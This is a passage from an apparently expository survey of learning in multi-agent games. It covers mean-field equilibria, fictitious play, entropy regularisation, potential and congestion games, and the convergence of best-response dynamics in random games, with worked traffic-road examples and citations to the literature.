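in markets of every size. Here $\tilde x$ is the level of a randomly chosen firm, and the second factor is 1 if that level is above $z$ and 0 otherwise. Levels at which firms have a large effect on others must therefore be rare. Under this condition and some smoothness assumptions, the gain from deviating shrinks to zero as the market grows.

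One can check the light-tail condition only after computing the equilibrium. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub, 2011) gives conditions on the model itself. Roughly, the approximation works if the returns to becoming larger diminish, because then no firm has a reason to grow much larger than the others. If the returns increase, a few firms may dominate, and the average may be a poor guide to what competitors will do. An equilibrium in which firms respond to the average may not exist.

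Another option is to model the dominant agent explicitly and average only the small ones. *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (2023) does this for games with one influential player.

*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a coordinator and many identical local agents, such as robots, that all share one reward. The coordinator can see only $k$ robots at a time. The coordinator and the robots take turns learning an approximate best response to each other. Their policies converge to an approximate equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$, so seeing four times as many robots halves the error bound.

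### Mean-field games

A *mean-field game* has infinitely many agents, none of whom has any influence alone. Chance then cancels out completely. If everyone follows the same policy, one can calculate exactly how the population's distribution over states will change over time. Let $\mu_t$ be this distribution at time $t$. The basic loop has two steps:

1. Hold all the distributions $\mu_0, \mu_1, \dots$ fixed and compute one agent's best response π. This is an ordinary MDP.
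2. Let everyone follow π and compute the distributions that result, using

$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_s \mu_t(s) \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t)$$

The algorithm then returns to step 1 with the new distributions. If the distributions stop changing, it has reached a *mean-field equilibrium*, in which the policy is a best response to a population that follows it.

Suppose that a very large number of drivers choose between two roads every morning. If a share $m$ of them takes road A, a trip on A costs $m$. A trip on road B costs $1 - m$ for the traffic there, plus 0.2 because the road is longer. In equilibrium both roads must cost the same, so

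$$m = 1.2 - m$$

and $m = 0.6$.

The basic loop never reaches the equilibrium. If 90% of drivers take A, then A costs 0.9 and B costs 0.3, so the best response is B. When everyone takes B, A costs nothing and B costs 1.2, so everyone switches to A. A then costs 1 and B costs 0.2, so everyone switches back. The table shows the share of drivers on road A for this loop and for two remedies, averaging and a softmax response.

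| Morning | Full best response | Average of all mornings so far | Softmax response, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.354 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.633 | 0.620 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.580 | 0.555 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.650 | 0.523 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.557 | 0.539 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.613 | 0.531 |
| Limit | none | 0.6 | 0.533 |

### Contraction

Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard condition for the basic loop to converge. Suppose that a change of δ in the distributions changes the best response by at most $c_1\delta$, and that a change of δ in the policy changes the resulting distributions by at most $c_2\delta$. A full round then multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most $c_1 c_2$. If

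$$c_1 c_2 < 1$$

the loop is a *contraction*, and it converges to the only equilibrium from any starting point. Convergence is fast. If $c_1c_2$ is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the error by a factor of about 1,000.

In the road example, $c_2$ is 1, but no finite $c_1$ exists because every driver's best response jumps from A to B when $m$ rises from 0.599 to 0.601.

Cui and Koeppl prove that the same thing happens in nearly all mean-field games with finitely many states, actions and time steps. A typical solver returns one of finitely many deterministic policies, so step 2 can produce only finitely many outcomes. As the input changes gradually, the output must therefore either stay constant or jump, and a contraction cannot jump because it is continuous.

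The loop may converge even if it isn't a contraction. For example, animals that hunt best in a herd could settle on any of several hunting grounds. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, so the loop isn't a contraction, because a contraction can have only one.

### Averaging

One remedy is to respond to the average of all past distributions instead of the latest one. Game theorists call this *fictitious play* and also use it for games with few players.

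On the roads, each new morning moves the average towards 0.6, although it may overshoot. Each morning has a weight of $1/k$ in an average of $k$ mornings, so the overshoots shrink. The average is within $0.6/k$ of the equilibrium, or within 0.006 after 100 mornings. The drivers' latest choices never settle, however, because on each morning after the first they all choose the same road as each other, and that road keeps changing. The solution is therefore the average policy of taking road A with probability 0.6.

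Averaging is sure to work only in some games. *Finite mean field games* (2018) uses a *monotonicity condition*, which the mathematicians Lasry and Lions made standard in this field. If $h(x, M)$ is the cost of being in state $x$ when the distribution is $M$, then

$$\sum_x \big(h(x, M) - h(x, M')\big)\big(M(x) - M'(x)\big) \ge 0$$

must hold for every pair of distributions $M$ and $M'$. Roughly, places must become more costly as they become more crowded. For the roads, with shares $m$ and $m'$ on A, each road contributes $(m - m')^2$, so the sum is $2(m - m')^2$ and the condition holds. It fails for the hunting animals, who benefit from company.

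*Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (Perrin, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) proves that the deviation gain then falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the time the process has run. The proof assumes that updates are continuous and that the crowd affects an agent's rewards but not its movements. For updates made in separate rounds, *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games* (2021) proves a slower rate for a class of games. The gain falls as $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

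If neither contraction nor monotonicity holds, there may be no fast method. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) prove in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that solving mean-field games is PPAD-complete in general, as is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. If the crowd affects how agents move, even finding a distribution that stays constant under a *given* policy can be PPAD-complete. Replacing the other agents with an average reduces the computation needed for each best response but does not make the equilibrium easy to find.

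### Entropy regularisation

The other common remedy is to smooth out the jumps in the best response. *Entropy regularisation* gives agents a bonus for randomising, equal to a *temperature* τ times the entropy of their policy:

$$-\tau \sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

The bonus is largest when all actions are equally likely. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, including what follows it, the best policy chooses $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$. This *softmax* response is the rule from Xu and colleagues' drone simulations, with β = 1/τ and a default policy that gives every action equal probability. A higher temperature τ makes choices more random.

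On the roads, A costs $2m - 1.2$ more than B, so the share of drivers who choose A next is

$$F(m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(2m - 1.2)/\tau}}$$

The slope of this function is

$$F'(m) = -\frac{2}{\tau}\, F(m)\big(1 - F(m)\big)$$

The product $F(1-F)$ is at most 1/4, which it reaches when $F$ is 1/2, so the slope is at most $1/(2\tau)$ in absolute value. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most $1/(2\tau)$. This factor is below 1 when $\tau$ is above 1/2, which guarantees convergence. At a temperature of 1, each round at least halves the error.

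The drawback is that the loop does not converge to the exact equilibrium, $m = 0.6$. The two roads have equal costs there, so softmax drivers would split evenly instead of 60 to 40. At a temperature of 1, they settle at $m = 0.533$, where the cost is 0.533 on A and 0.667 on B. A driver could reduce their average cost by about 0.06 per trip by always taking A.

Lowering the temperature helps only until the loop stops converging. At a temperature of 1/2, the share of drivers on road A settles at about 55%. At 1/4, it swings between about 4% and 99%.

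Cui and Koeppl prove a general version of the threshold. If all actions are equally likely by default, a softmax loop is a contraction when

$$\tau > \frac{|A|(|A| - 1)}{2}\, K_Q K_\Psi$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $K_Q$ measures how strongly the values of actions depend on the distribution, and $K_\Psi$ how strongly the distribution depends on the policy. For the two roads the formula gives 1, twice the temperature that is actually sufficient. They also prove that equilibria at temperatures close to zero are approximate Nash equilibria for large finite populations. Whether some temperature is both high enough to converge and low enough to be accurate depends on the game.

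Cui and Koeppl reduce the distortion by changing the default policy. They run the loop to convergence, make the result the new default, and start again. On the roads at a temperature of 1, the first four runs end at 0.533, 0.555, 0.570 and 0.580, and further runs approach 0.6. However, the more uneven the default policy, the higher the temperature their theorem requires.

One can also combine softmax responses with averaging. Eich, Fabian and colleagues (2026), in *Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces*, tested this on a game similar to the road example. At a temperature of 1, both the plain softmax loop and the averaged one converged. At 0.1, the plain loop oscillated while the averaged one still converged, and to a policy with a smaller deviation gain. On a randomly generated game, averaging worked at temperatures down to 0.002 but failed at 0.001.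 (Temperatures are in units of payoff, so these numbers do not carry over to other games.)

Eich and colleagues also show how regularisation can distort predictions. In their epidemic model, agents can protect themselves against infection. Few become infected at low temperatures, but the infected share of the population grows as the temperature rises from 0.1 to 10. This happens only because the agents act more randomly, since the disease and the costs of protection stay the same. Anyone using such a model to forecast an epidemic should therefore check that the answer does not depend on the temperature.

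Regularisation remains standard because it makes convergence proofs possible. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026), for example, proves fast convergence to a unique equilibrium for agents who care about their long-run average reward. A shorter horizon can also help. *Approximation of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria via Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Equilibria* (2025) shows that a regularised loop can be a contraction over a finite horizon even when the infinite-horizon version is not.

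### When agents cannot see everything

Mean-field games also simplify partial observation. Saldi, Başar and Raginsky study agents who receive only noisy signals of their own states in *Approximate Nash Equilibria in Partially Observed Stochastic Games with Mean-Field Interactions* (2017). Once the distributions are fixed, each agent faces a POMDP, but its belief has to cover only its own state and not what the others have seen. This is because, in an infinite population, the distribution is predictable and one agent's observations do not affect it.

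Saldi and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, and that its policy is an ε-equilibrium for any sufficiently large finite population. This guarantee covers only deviations that rely on the agent's own observations, so an agent that could also see the others might gain more than ε by deviating. The proof also does not show that the two-step loop finds the equilibrium.

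In a finite population, the distribution of agents' states fluctuates, so it helps if an agent can observe that distribution. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022) show in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* that an agent faces an ordinary MDP if it observes its own state and the current distribution, and all the other agents follow the same memoryless policy. If it can't observe the distribution, or the others follow different policies, its problem is in general only a POMDP.

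Shocks that hit everyone at once are harder to handle because they do not average out, even in an infinite population. If a storm may close a road, drivers cannot predict the traffic from the policy alone. For industry-wide shocks such as recessions, Weintraub and colleagues let a firm's strategy depend on the current shock and a short summary of earlier ones. *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games* (2026) trains policies with memory for games that combine such shocks with partial observation.

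### Back to a finite number of agents

Suppose that $N$ drivers each take road A with probability 0.6, the mean-field solution. A driver who takes A adds $1/N$ to the traffic there. The expected cost is $0.6 + 0.4/N$ on A and $0.6 + 0.6/N$ on B, so a driver gains $0.08/N$ on average by always taking A instead of taking it with probability 0.6. With 100 drivers, the gain is 0.0008.

A driver who could see the others' choices before setting off would gain much more. With 100 drivers, the share on A typically differs from 0.6 by about 0.05, and choosing the emptier road would save about 0.04 per trip. This saving shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it takes 10,000 drivers to reduce it to 0.004.

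Yardim and colleagues prove a similar rate for games that last several steps. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $L$ the most by which one step can multiply a difference between two distributions. If $L$ is not 1, the deviation gain is at most of order

$$\frac{H^2 (1 - L^H)}{(1 - L)\sqrt{N}}$$

If $L$ is above 1, this grows exponentially with $H$.

They also show that this can happen in a game with six states and two actions. In the infinite population, half the agents are on the left and half on the right at every second step. A finite population is slightly unbalanced by chance, and the game multiplies the imbalance by about five every two steps. With a million agents, an initial imbalance of one in a thousand grows to include the whole population within about nine steps. After that, the mean-field policy responds to a balanced population that no longer exists. In a game of $H$ steps,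 the deviation gain is proportional to $H$ unless the number of agents is at least of order $2^H$, which is about a billion for 30 steps.

The same problem affects games with an infinite horizon. In a similar example with a discount factor of 0.95, Yardim and colleagues' lower bound on the gain falls in proportion to $N^{-0.074}$, so multiplying the number of agents by a million reduces the bound by only 64%. The problem does not arise if the crowd affects only the agents' rewards and not how they move, because then $L$ is at most 1.

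Most results of this kind bound an average gain, so a few agents could still have much to gain. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) proves that under a strong smoothness condition the gain becomes small for every agent, whatever its starting state. Under a more common condition, it proves this for all agents except those with extreme starting states, and the range of states covered grows with the population.

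Even a good approximation may miss some equilibria of the finite game. *Discrete Mean Field Games* (2019) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. A finite number of players who meet repeatedly can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who defects. In an infinite population, a single defection does not change the distribution, so the other players would not notice or punish it. The cooperative equilibria therefore have no counterpart in the mean-field game, however many players the finite game has.

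## In which games does the loop settle, and how often does it cycle?

Replacing the other agents with an average makes each best response easier to compute, but the loop can still cycle, as it did for the drivers on two roads. Whether it settles depends on how the agents' payoffs are related and on the order of updating. Researchers have proved that it always settles in a few kinds of game. For games in general, they have worked out how often it settles when the payoffs are random.

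### Potential games

In a *potential game*, a single function Φ, the *potential*, keeps track of every agent's incentives. If one agent changes its policy and the others stay put, Φ changes by the same amount as that agent's payoff:

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

*Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) credits Rosenthal with introducing potentials in 1973, and Monderer and Shapley with studying them extensively in 1996. Team games are the simplest potential games, since the shared reward is itself a potential.

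A game can also have a potential when its agents have different rewards. Rosenthal studied *congestion games*, in which agents choose among shared resources and the reward from using each resource depends only on how many agents use it. Suppose three drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 10, 20 or 30 minutes with one, two or three drivers on it, and road B takes 15, 25 or 35. For each road, we add up the times for one driver, two drivers and so on, up to the number using it. The potential Φ is minus the total for both roads, because drivers want short times.

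| Drivers on A and B | Time on A | Time on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 30 | – | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 |
| 2 and 1 | 20 | 15 | 10 + 20 + 15 = 45 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 25 | 10 + 15 + 25 = 50 |
| 0 and 3 | – | 35 | 15 + 25 + 35 = 75 |

If all three take A and one moves to B, that driver's time falls from 30 to 15, and the sum falls by the same 15. The two changes are equal in every congestion game, because a driver who switches removes the last term from one road's sum, which is the driver's old time, and adds the next term to the other's, which is the new time.

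If agents update one at a time and change policy only when they gain, the argument for teams also applies here, with Φ in place of the shared reward. Every change raises Φ, so with finitely many policies the changes must stop, and they can stop only at a Nash equilibrium in which nobody mixes (a *pure* equilibrium). The three drivers always end up with two on A and one on B. The order of updates doesn't matter, as long as every agent that could gain eventually gets a turn. The proof also works if Φ rises by a different amount than the agent's payoff, as long as it rises whenever the payoff does.

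The proof fails when players update simultaneously. With two players, simultaneous updates produce two separate chains of responses. Player 1's starting action determines player 2's next action, which determines player 1's action after that, and so on. Player 2's starting action begins the other chain. In a potential game each chain reaches an equilibrium, but if they reach different ones, the players alternate forever between two mismatched pairs of actions. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb proved in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* (2025) that this happens in two-player random potential games with enough actions. In their simulations with three or more players, simultaneous updates usually reached an equilibrium, and did so quickly.

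### How long can it take?

The proof shows that the loop stops, but it might visit an enormous number of policy combinations first. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) reports that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is complete for a class called PLS. This class contains problems of finding a solution that no small change can improve, where one can quickly check whether an improving change exists. A fast algorithm for congestion games would therefore solve every problem in the class quickly. *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) adds that step-by-step improvement can take exponentially many steps. In some congestion games, however, the agents' sets of options have a structure that makes best responses converge in polynomial time.

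Updating agents in a fixed order can be slow even when the problem is easy. Suppose each state of an MDP with $n$ states and two actions per state is controlled by a separate agent, and all the agents share the total reward from a random starting state. This is a team game, so updating one agent at a time must eventually stop. Each update changes the action in one state, which makes the loop a form of *policy iteration*, a standard method for solving MDPs. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) cites a lower bound of order $2^n$ on the number of steps when only one state changes at a time. For 50 states, that is about $10^{15}$ steps, although a single planner could solve the same MDP in polynomial time. *An exponential lower bound for Cunningham's rule* (2013) proves an exponential lower bound for a rule that goes through the possible changes in a fixed rotation.

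The loop is much faster if an ε-equilibrium is good enough. Let each agent change policy only if it gains more than ε. Every change then raises Φ by more than ε, so the number of changes is less than

$$\frac{\Phi_{\max} - \Phi_{\min}}{\varepsilon}$$

If a team's total reward lies between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.01 allows fewer than 100 policy changes, however many policies there are. Slow cases must therefore involve very many tiny gains, or payoffs that are huge compared with ε.

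*Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) applies this argument to *Markov potential games*, which have a potential for total rewards over time. With discount factor γ, the loop needs at most on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)\varepsilon)$ rounds, even if each best response is only accurate to within ε/2. The coordinator and robots that Anand and Karmarkar study also reach an approximate equilibrium, because their approximate best responses keep raising a common potential.

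More cautious updating is not always faster. Fictitious play, which responds to the average of past policies, can take doubly exponential time in potential games with many players, according to *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026). Speed can also depend on whether players allow for each other's mistakes. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) describes a potential game in which ordinary best responses settle in polynomially many steps, while best responses that allow for small mistakes can take exponentially many, and another game in which the reverse is true.

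### Other games with guarantees

An action is *dominated* if some other action earns more whatever the other agents do. In a *dominance-solvable* game, repeatedly deleting dominated actions, including those that become dominated after earlier deletions, leaves each agent with a single action. The prisoner's dilemma takes one round of deletions. With two Cournot firms, outputs above 6 are dominated. Once those are deleted, outputs below 3 are dominated too, and further rounds narrow the range towards 4.

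Simultaneous updates settle in these games too. A best response is never dominated, so after the first round all agents use actions that survive the first deletion. Their next best responses survive the second deletion, and this continues until only one combination of actions remains.

A game has *monotone best replies* if an agent's best response never falls when the others' actions rise. For example, a firm may want to advertise more when its competitors do. If everyone starts at the lowest action, the first best responses can only be higher or equal, so the second ones are at least as high as the first, and so on. With finitely many actions, the loop must reach an equilibrium. From other starting points, simultaneous updates may cycle, as they did for the two teammates who kept swapping choices.

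In *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2011) study populations so large that one agent's choice has a negligible effect on the others. An agent's payoff depends only on its own action and on how many others choose each action. Each agent keeps one strategy for a number of rounds, occasionally tries another, and then adopts whichever earned the most on average. Agents don't need to know the payoffs in advance or observe each other.

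If simultaneous best responses settle in such a game, even when agents make slightly suboptimal choices, this kind of learning provably reaches an approximate equilibrium. The number of updates depends on how many best responses the loop needs, not on the number of agents. If all agents have the same payoffs and best responses are unique, the loop needs at most as many rounds as there are actions. In simulations, thousands of agents converged within a few thousand rounds. With few agents, or payoffs that jump when the population changes slightly, learning was very slow or failed.

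The theorem requires the loop to settle even when the population is large. Best responses cycle in the road game with very many drivers, so the theorem does not apply to it. Kash and colleagues argue that the condition is still useful because engineers often design the games that their systems play. They mention models of internet routing and congestion control in which best responses converge.

### Settling in the wrong place

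A potential game may have several equilibria, and the loop may stop at a poor one. This can happen even if the potential has a single peak. Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, give an example in which two agents choose numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −100 and 100 and share the reward

$$5 - |x_1 + x_2| - 0.1\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$$

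The best choice is (0, 0), which gives a reward of 5. But if agent 1 starts at 4 and agent 2 updates first, agent 2 chooses −4 to make the sum zero. If agent 1 then moved from 4 to 3, it would lose 1 because the sum would no longer be zero, and gain only 0.7 from the last term. It therefore stays at 4, and the loop stops at (4, −4) with a reward of 1.8.

| Agent 1 starts at | Loop stops at | Reward |
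|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 5 |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 4.8 |
| 4 | (4, −4) | 1.8 |
| 10 | (5, −5) | 0 |

From (4, −4), the reward would rise steadily if both agents moved towards zero together, but neither can start the move alone because the absolute value creates a sharp ridge. Replacing $|x_1 + x_2|$ with its square smooths the ridge. Each update then brings the agents about 9% closer to zero, and they are within 0.04 of it after 50 updates.

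Krishnan K.S. and colleagues prove this for a broader class of games, in which each agent's payoff is a shared benefit plus a term that depends only on its own choice. If these terms are concave, which rules out separate peaks, and the shared benefit is smooth, iterated best response reaches the highest point of the potential. They also add a small term to the payoffs to make this point unique. For shared benefits with sharp ridges, they have a coordinator change everyone's choices at once by repeatedly maximising a simpler function that never exceeds the potential and equals it at the current point.

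Some games limit how bad an equilibrium can be. Let $V(\pi)$ be the agents' total payoff under policies π, and $V^*$ the highest possible total. Suppose that for any π, if each agent in turn switches alone to its part of the best joint policy, the payoffs they would get add up to at least $\alpha V^* - \beta V(\pi)$. By definition, no agent can gain more from such a switch than its deviation gain, so

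$$V(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha V^* - \text{NashConv}(\pi)}{1 + \beta}$$

If α and β are both 1, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total, and a NashConv of 0.2 lowers this guarantee by 0.1. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* uses this kind of bound for Markov potential games. In *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games*, Chen et al. (2026) derived similar guarantees for learning algorithms that update one agent at a time, and found in experiments that updating this way improved cooperation. But no positive α works for the game in which the teammates can get stuck at 0 instead of 100, because either would score −10 by switching alone.

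Random mistakes can also push agents towards a worse equilibrium. Suppose two hunters each get 4 if both hunt a stag, a hunter who hunts a stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who hunts hares always gets 3. In a large population that meets in random pairs, hunting stags is the best response only if more than three quarters of the others do it. If everyone hunts stags, mistakes by just over a quarter of the population make hares the better choice. Switching from hares to stags takes mistakes by over three quarters. Hares are the *risk-dominant* choice, meaning the better one against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium instead of the one with the highest payoffs.

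### Best-response graphs

A *best-response graph* helps in analyzing games without a potential. Each point is a *profile*, which lists one action for every player. An arrow leads from one profile to another if a single player can make that change by switching to a best response that strictly improves their payoff. Pure equilibria are the points with no arrows leading out.

The graph of a potential game has no cycles. A game is *weakly acyclic* if from every profile some path of arrows leads to a pure equilibrium, although other paths may cycle. In such games, whether the loop settles can depend on the order in which agents update.

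Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022) show this in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* with three players who each have actions 1 and 2. The following game behaves like theirs. When player 1 chooses 2, the other two play matching pennies: player 2 wants to differ from player 3, and player 3 wants to match player 2. When player 1 chooses 1, player 2 prefers action 2 and player 3 prefers action 1, whatever the other does. Player 1 prefers action 1 only if player 2 chooses 2 and player 3 chooses 1. The only pure equilibrium is therefore (1, 2, 1).

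Suppose that the players start at (1, 1, 1) and update in the order 1, 2, 3:

| Turn | Player | Profile afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (2, 1, 1) |
| 2 | 2 | (2, 2, 1) |
| 3 | 3 | (2, 2, 2) |
| 4 | 1 | (2, 2, 2) |
| 5 | 2 | (2, 1, 2) |
| 6 | 3 | (2, 1, 1) |
| 7 | 1 | (2, 1, 1) |
| 8 | 2 | (2, 2, 1) |

The same moves then repeat forever. Player 1 would like to switch at (2, 2, 1), which would lead straight to the equilibrium, but it is always player 3's turn at that point.

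With a random order, players 1 and 3 are equally likely to move first from (2, 2, 1), so the players escape the cycle with probability one half each time they reach that profile. The chance that they are still cycling after ten visits is about one in a thousand.

Random order does not help if a cycle has no exit. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) describes a result by Hart and Mas-Colell about rules that use only a player's own preferences and everyone's latest actions. For games with three or more players, apart from the smallest, no such rule is guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The proof uses a game with a cycle in which only one player wants to move at each profile, and that move always leads to the next profile in the cycle.

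### How often does the loop settle in a random game?

To find out how common such cycles are, researchers study games in which every payoff is an independent random number. Each action is then equally likely to be a player's best response, and ties have probability zero.

A random game has one pure equilibrium on average. Each of its $M$ profiles is an equilibrium with probability $1/M$, because every player's action has to be the best of its options. In large games the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution, so at least one exists with probability $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%.

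Heinrich and colleagues proved that a fixed rotation rarely finds an equilibrium in large games. Let $q$ be the number of combinations of the other players' actions that a player can face. (If players have different numbers of actions, use the player with the most.) With $n > 2$ players, the probability that the loop settles is between

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{q}} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{6n\sqrt{\log q}}{\sqrt{q}}$$

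With two actions each, $q$ is $2^{n-1}$. The upper limit is then about 3.5% for 30 players and 0.17% for 40.

The $\sqrt{q}$ arises as in the birthday problem. When a player faces a combination of the others' strategies that it has faced before, it gives the same response, and in a fixed rotation all later play then repeats too. Such a repeat becomes likely after roughly $\sqrt{q}$ rounds. Each new profile has only about a $1/q$ chance of being an equilibrium, so the chance of finding one before play repeats is roughly $\sqrt{q} \times 1/q = 1/\sqrt{q}$.

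Choosing the next player at random finds an equilibrium much more often than a fixed order does, because a different player may move when a profile comes up again. Amiet and colleagues proved that with two actions per player, random order finds a pure equilibrium in nearly all large games that have one. Heinrich and colleagues saw the same in simulations with more actions, as long as there were at least three players, and conjectured that it holds in general.

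Johnston and colleagues have since supplied most of the proof. They call a game *connected* if it has a pure equilibrium and best responses can lead from every profile that isn't an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. A connected game is weakly acyclic, so the loop is certain to settle eventually if players update in a random order. Their 2023 paper shows that, among games with a pure equilibrium, the share that are not connected shrinks exponentially with the number of players when players greatly outnumber actions. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the number of actions grows, the connected share of these games approaches 98.7% for three players and 99.998% for four.

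Potential games, by contrast, are extremely rare among random games. Suppose ten players have two actions each, and fix the actions of all but the first two. Each of these two has a best response to each of the other's actions, which gives 16 possible patterns, and two of them form a cycle like the one in matching pennies. There are $2^8 = 256$ ways to fix the others' actions, so the probability that none of them produces such a cycle, as a potential game requires, is $(7/8)^{256}$, or about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$. The classic proof therefore covers almost none of the random games in which the loop can settle.

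These results do not cover how long a random order takes. Johnston and colleagues expect exponential time for a closely related rule, in which each player independently updates or waits. Heinrich and colleagues tested an intermediate option, which repeats a random list of players. Longer lists reached an equilibrium more often but took more steps when they did. In potential games, every such order reaches an equilibrium, and Durand and Gaujal found that a plain rotation is the fastest on average.

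### Two players

With only two players, a random order is no better than a rotation. If the same player moves twice in a row, nothing changes the second time, so both orders visit the same profiles. Heinrich and colleagues calculated that with $m$ actions each, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{m}}$$

for large $m$. This is about 18% for 100 actions and 1.8% for 10,000. The players start repeating themselves after about $\sqrt{2m}$ updates, which is 14 for 100 actions. The chance that they are still visiting new profiles after three times as many is about 1%.

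Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza showed that two players will very probably reach a pure equilibrium in a large random game that has one if each switches to any action that improves its payoff, rather than always to its best response. A player may have many improving actions at a profile but only one best response, so an imperfect best-response oracle can sometimes help the loop escape a cycle.

Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, counted the places where two players can end up, for several relationships between their payoffs. The table gives averages when each player has $m$ actions, with values for $m = 100$ in brackets. The last column includes pure equilibria. Its entries are leading terms for large $m$, except in the last row, where the entry is exact.

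| Payoffs | Pure equilibria | Cycles and equilibria together |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | ½ log m (2.3) |
| Symmetric: the players have the same payoffs with roles swapped | 2 − 1/m (1.99) | ¾ log m (3.5) |
| Zero-sum | (m!)²/(2m−1)! (practically 0) | ½ log m (2.3) |
| Identical | m²/(2m−1) (50.3) | m²/(2m−1) (50.3) |

Unless the players' interests are identical, a large game has only a few equilibria or cycles in which the loop can end. With independent payoffs and a million actions, the average number is about seven. In a game with $m$ actions, the longest cycle typically involves on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ of them.

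The loop settles least often in zero-sum games, because most have no pure equilibrium. When each player has ten actions, only about one random zero-sum game in 9,200 has one. In the rest, the loop must cycle, regardless of where it starts or the order in which players update.

Karelas and colleagues cite simulations by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, who tested other learning methods, such as reinforcement learning and fictitious play, on random two-player games. A game's best-response cycles predicted whether these methods converged.

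### Slightly aligned payoffs

Most real games lie between independent and identical payoffs. Mimun and colleagues model this range by giving the two players the same payoff at each profile with probability $p$, and independent payoffs otherwise, so the players are a team when $p = 1$.

They proved that for any fixed $p$ above zero, the probability that the loop settles approaches 1 as the number of actions grows. At $p = 0$ it approaches 0. One reason is that even a little agreement creates many more equilibria. The average number is

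$$p\,\frac{m^2}{2m-1} + (1 - p)$$

With 1,000 actions each and $p = 0.1$, that is about 51 instead of one.

A rough calculation shows how large the game must be for the loop to settle reliably. Suppose each player has $m$ actions. After player 1 best responds, its payoff is the highest of $m$ random numbers. With probability $p$, player 2 gets the same high payoff, and then there is about an even chance that player 2 has no better action. Each update therefore ends the search with probability of about $p/2$, so the search takes about $2/p$ updates. It has to finish before the players start repeating themselves, which happens after about $\sqrt{2m}$ updates. At $p = 0.1$, the two numbers are equal when $m = 200$, so the loop should settle reliably only when $m$ is much larger than 200.

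Mimun and colleagues show that when players have identical payoffs, the search takes an average of $e - 1$ (about 1.7) updates in large games. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues report that their results on simultaneous updates also hold outside potential games if the players' payoffs are sufficiently correlated.

### From random games to real ones

When agents act over several steps, each action in these theorems is a whole policy. If two agents each have two actions and two observations per step, each agent has $2^{31}$ policies over five steps. For a random game of that size, the two-player formula gives about a 1 in 26,000 chance of settling, but there are good reasons not to apply this number to a real game.

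The formula assumes that all $2^{62}$ pairs of policies have unrelated payoffs. In a real game, the payoffs all follow from one fairly short description of states, observations and rewards, so similar policies tend to earn similar amounts. On the fifth step, for example, an agent may be in any of 16 situations, each arising in one play in 16 on average. Changing the action in one of them usually has little effect on the total.

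A game's structure can help the loop settle or prevent it from settling. JESP usually settled quickly on standard team problems, even though the agents had enormous numbers of policies. Poker is also highly structured, but its equilibria require players to mix, so a loop that returns only pure policies can't settle there. The theorems on random games count only pure equilibria, so they don't help with games like poker.

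Multi-step games also have many ties. For example, if an opponent never raises, all replies to a raise are equally good. Johnston and colleagues prove their theorems only for games without ties, and they know of no comparable results for games with ties and more than two actions per player.

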